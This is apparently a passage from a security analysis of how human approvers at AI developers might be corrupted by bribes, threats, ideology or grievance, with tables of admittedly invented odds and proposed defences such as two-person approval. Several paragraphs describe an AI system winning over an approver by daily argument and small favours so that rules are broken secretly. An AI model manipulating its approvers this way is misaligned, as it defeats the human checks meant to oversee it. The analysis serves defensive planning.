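| Bribe offered | $2m | $1m |
| Harm threatened | None | $1m |
| Cost to the group if the official agrees | $4m | $1m |
| Cost to the group if he refuses | Nothing | $1m |
| Smallest favour worth the attempt | $4m | $2m |

The last row matters most to an employer. Adding a threat halves the bribe and makes the attempt worthwhile for recruiters who want something worth only $2 million or $3 million, which would not justify a bribe alone.

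If 80 per cent of officials would give in, the cheapest plan is a $400,000 bribe and a $1.6 million threat, because the group would seldom have to carry out the threat. A real campaign by the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, shows that threats can work even when few are carried out. In June 2002 it demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

There is also evidence that recruiters turn to threats when bribes stop working. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) studied Italian towns where the mayor's cabinet received higher pay. The better-paid officials did more to prevent corruption in public contracts, and criminals attacked them more often. The improvement came from officials changing their behaviour rather than from better people taking the job.

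The model's conclusion that a recruiter always uses both money and threats depends on the assumption that the first small threat has almost no downside for the recruiter. This seems doubtful when the target is an approver in an office. He may report even a mild threat to the security team, while a friendly offer might only have made him uncomfortable. A recruiter who fears being reported could reasonably use money alone.

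Money may combine better with an excuse. If someone convinces the approver that the action is harmless, the $1 million moral cost included in *c* disappears. In the example, an approval worth $500,000 would then justify an attempt that uses both a bribe and a threat. The size of that drop comes from the squared costs, but a drop of some size is plausible. Gregg Bergersen took cash and believed his information was going to a friendly government.

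A mixture of motives would probably turn an approver, but almost any case can be described that way, so this helps an employer only if the motives are specified. The most worrying combination seems to be an inducement together with a reason to think the approval does no harm, because neither would necessarily frighten the approver into reporting it.

### How the recruiter changes the order

The next table changes only the chance that the recruiter can reach the approver, and keeps the invented figures for openness, producing the approval and staying hidden. Each cell gives that chance, followed by successes per 1,000 approvers.

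| Motive | Foreign state | Colleague or executive | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.8: 12.0 | 0.2: 3.0 | 0.1: 1.5 |
| Ideology | 0.3: 7.3 | 0.4: 9.7 | 0.9: 21.9 |
| Compromise | 0.4: 6.0 | 0.2: 3.0 | 0.3: 4.5 |
| Ego or grievance | 0.3: 6.3 | 0.9: 18.9 | 0.6: 12.6 |

These figures are only judgements expressed as numbers, but there are reasons for them. A state can pay in advance and in private, but it may struggle to find an approver who shares its cause, so its most likely method is money backed by pressure. Companies may find this method hard to stop. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

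A colleague would look suspicious offering cash, but can easily offer praise, friendship or a better job. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can also often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

An AI system can argue with the approver every day, but its promises of money are hard to believe. It is therefore most likely to turn the approver through conviction, probably helped by small favours. That would change if the system controlled money or could contact the approver from outside accounts.

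### What to protect first

| If this motive ranks first | Protection that follows | Observation that would lower its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Assign requests at random, so that a briber can't choose who decides | Approvers report nearly all realistic test bribes |
| Ideology | Have someone who doesn't share the approver's views check the written reasons | Approvers whom an AI persuades that a rule is foolish still refuse to break it secretly |
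| Compromise | Promise that reporting a secret or threat won't cost the approver the job | After such a promise, approvers report many bribe offers but almost no threats |
| Ego or grievance | Hear complaints quickly and let aggrieved approvers move to other work | Aggrieved approvers pass no more planted bad requests than contented ones |

A company could make some of these observations itself. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) includes occasional employee integrity tests in the fourth of its five security levels. But test bribes can damage trust, and an approver who reports an offer of $10,000 might still accept $2 million. The test for ideology would also need volunteers who agreed beforehand to let researchers try to influence them.

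Promising to protect people who report threats can also shield guilty people. Dal Bó and colleagues show that legal immunity for officials reduces corruption where courts are bad at dismissing false charges, because it removes one way to threaten honest officials, but mostly shelters guilty officials where courts are good at it. A company with reliable investigators should therefore protect an approver who reports a threat, but still investigate what he has approved.

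Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action helps against every motive, but more against some than others. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it before a company releases a new model, and RAND lists it among the measures for sensitive access to a model's weights. By the figures in the first table, a briber who has to corrupt two randomly chosen approvers separately would succeed about once in 18,000 attempts, versus once in 133 for a single approver.

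Beliefs spread more easily than bribes because colleagues talk and often think alike. If an argument that wins over one approver has a one in five chance of also winning over the second, it would win over both about once in 340 attempts, compared with once in 69 for a single approver. A company that requires two signatures should therefore worry relatively more about ideology, and should choose the second approver from a different team.
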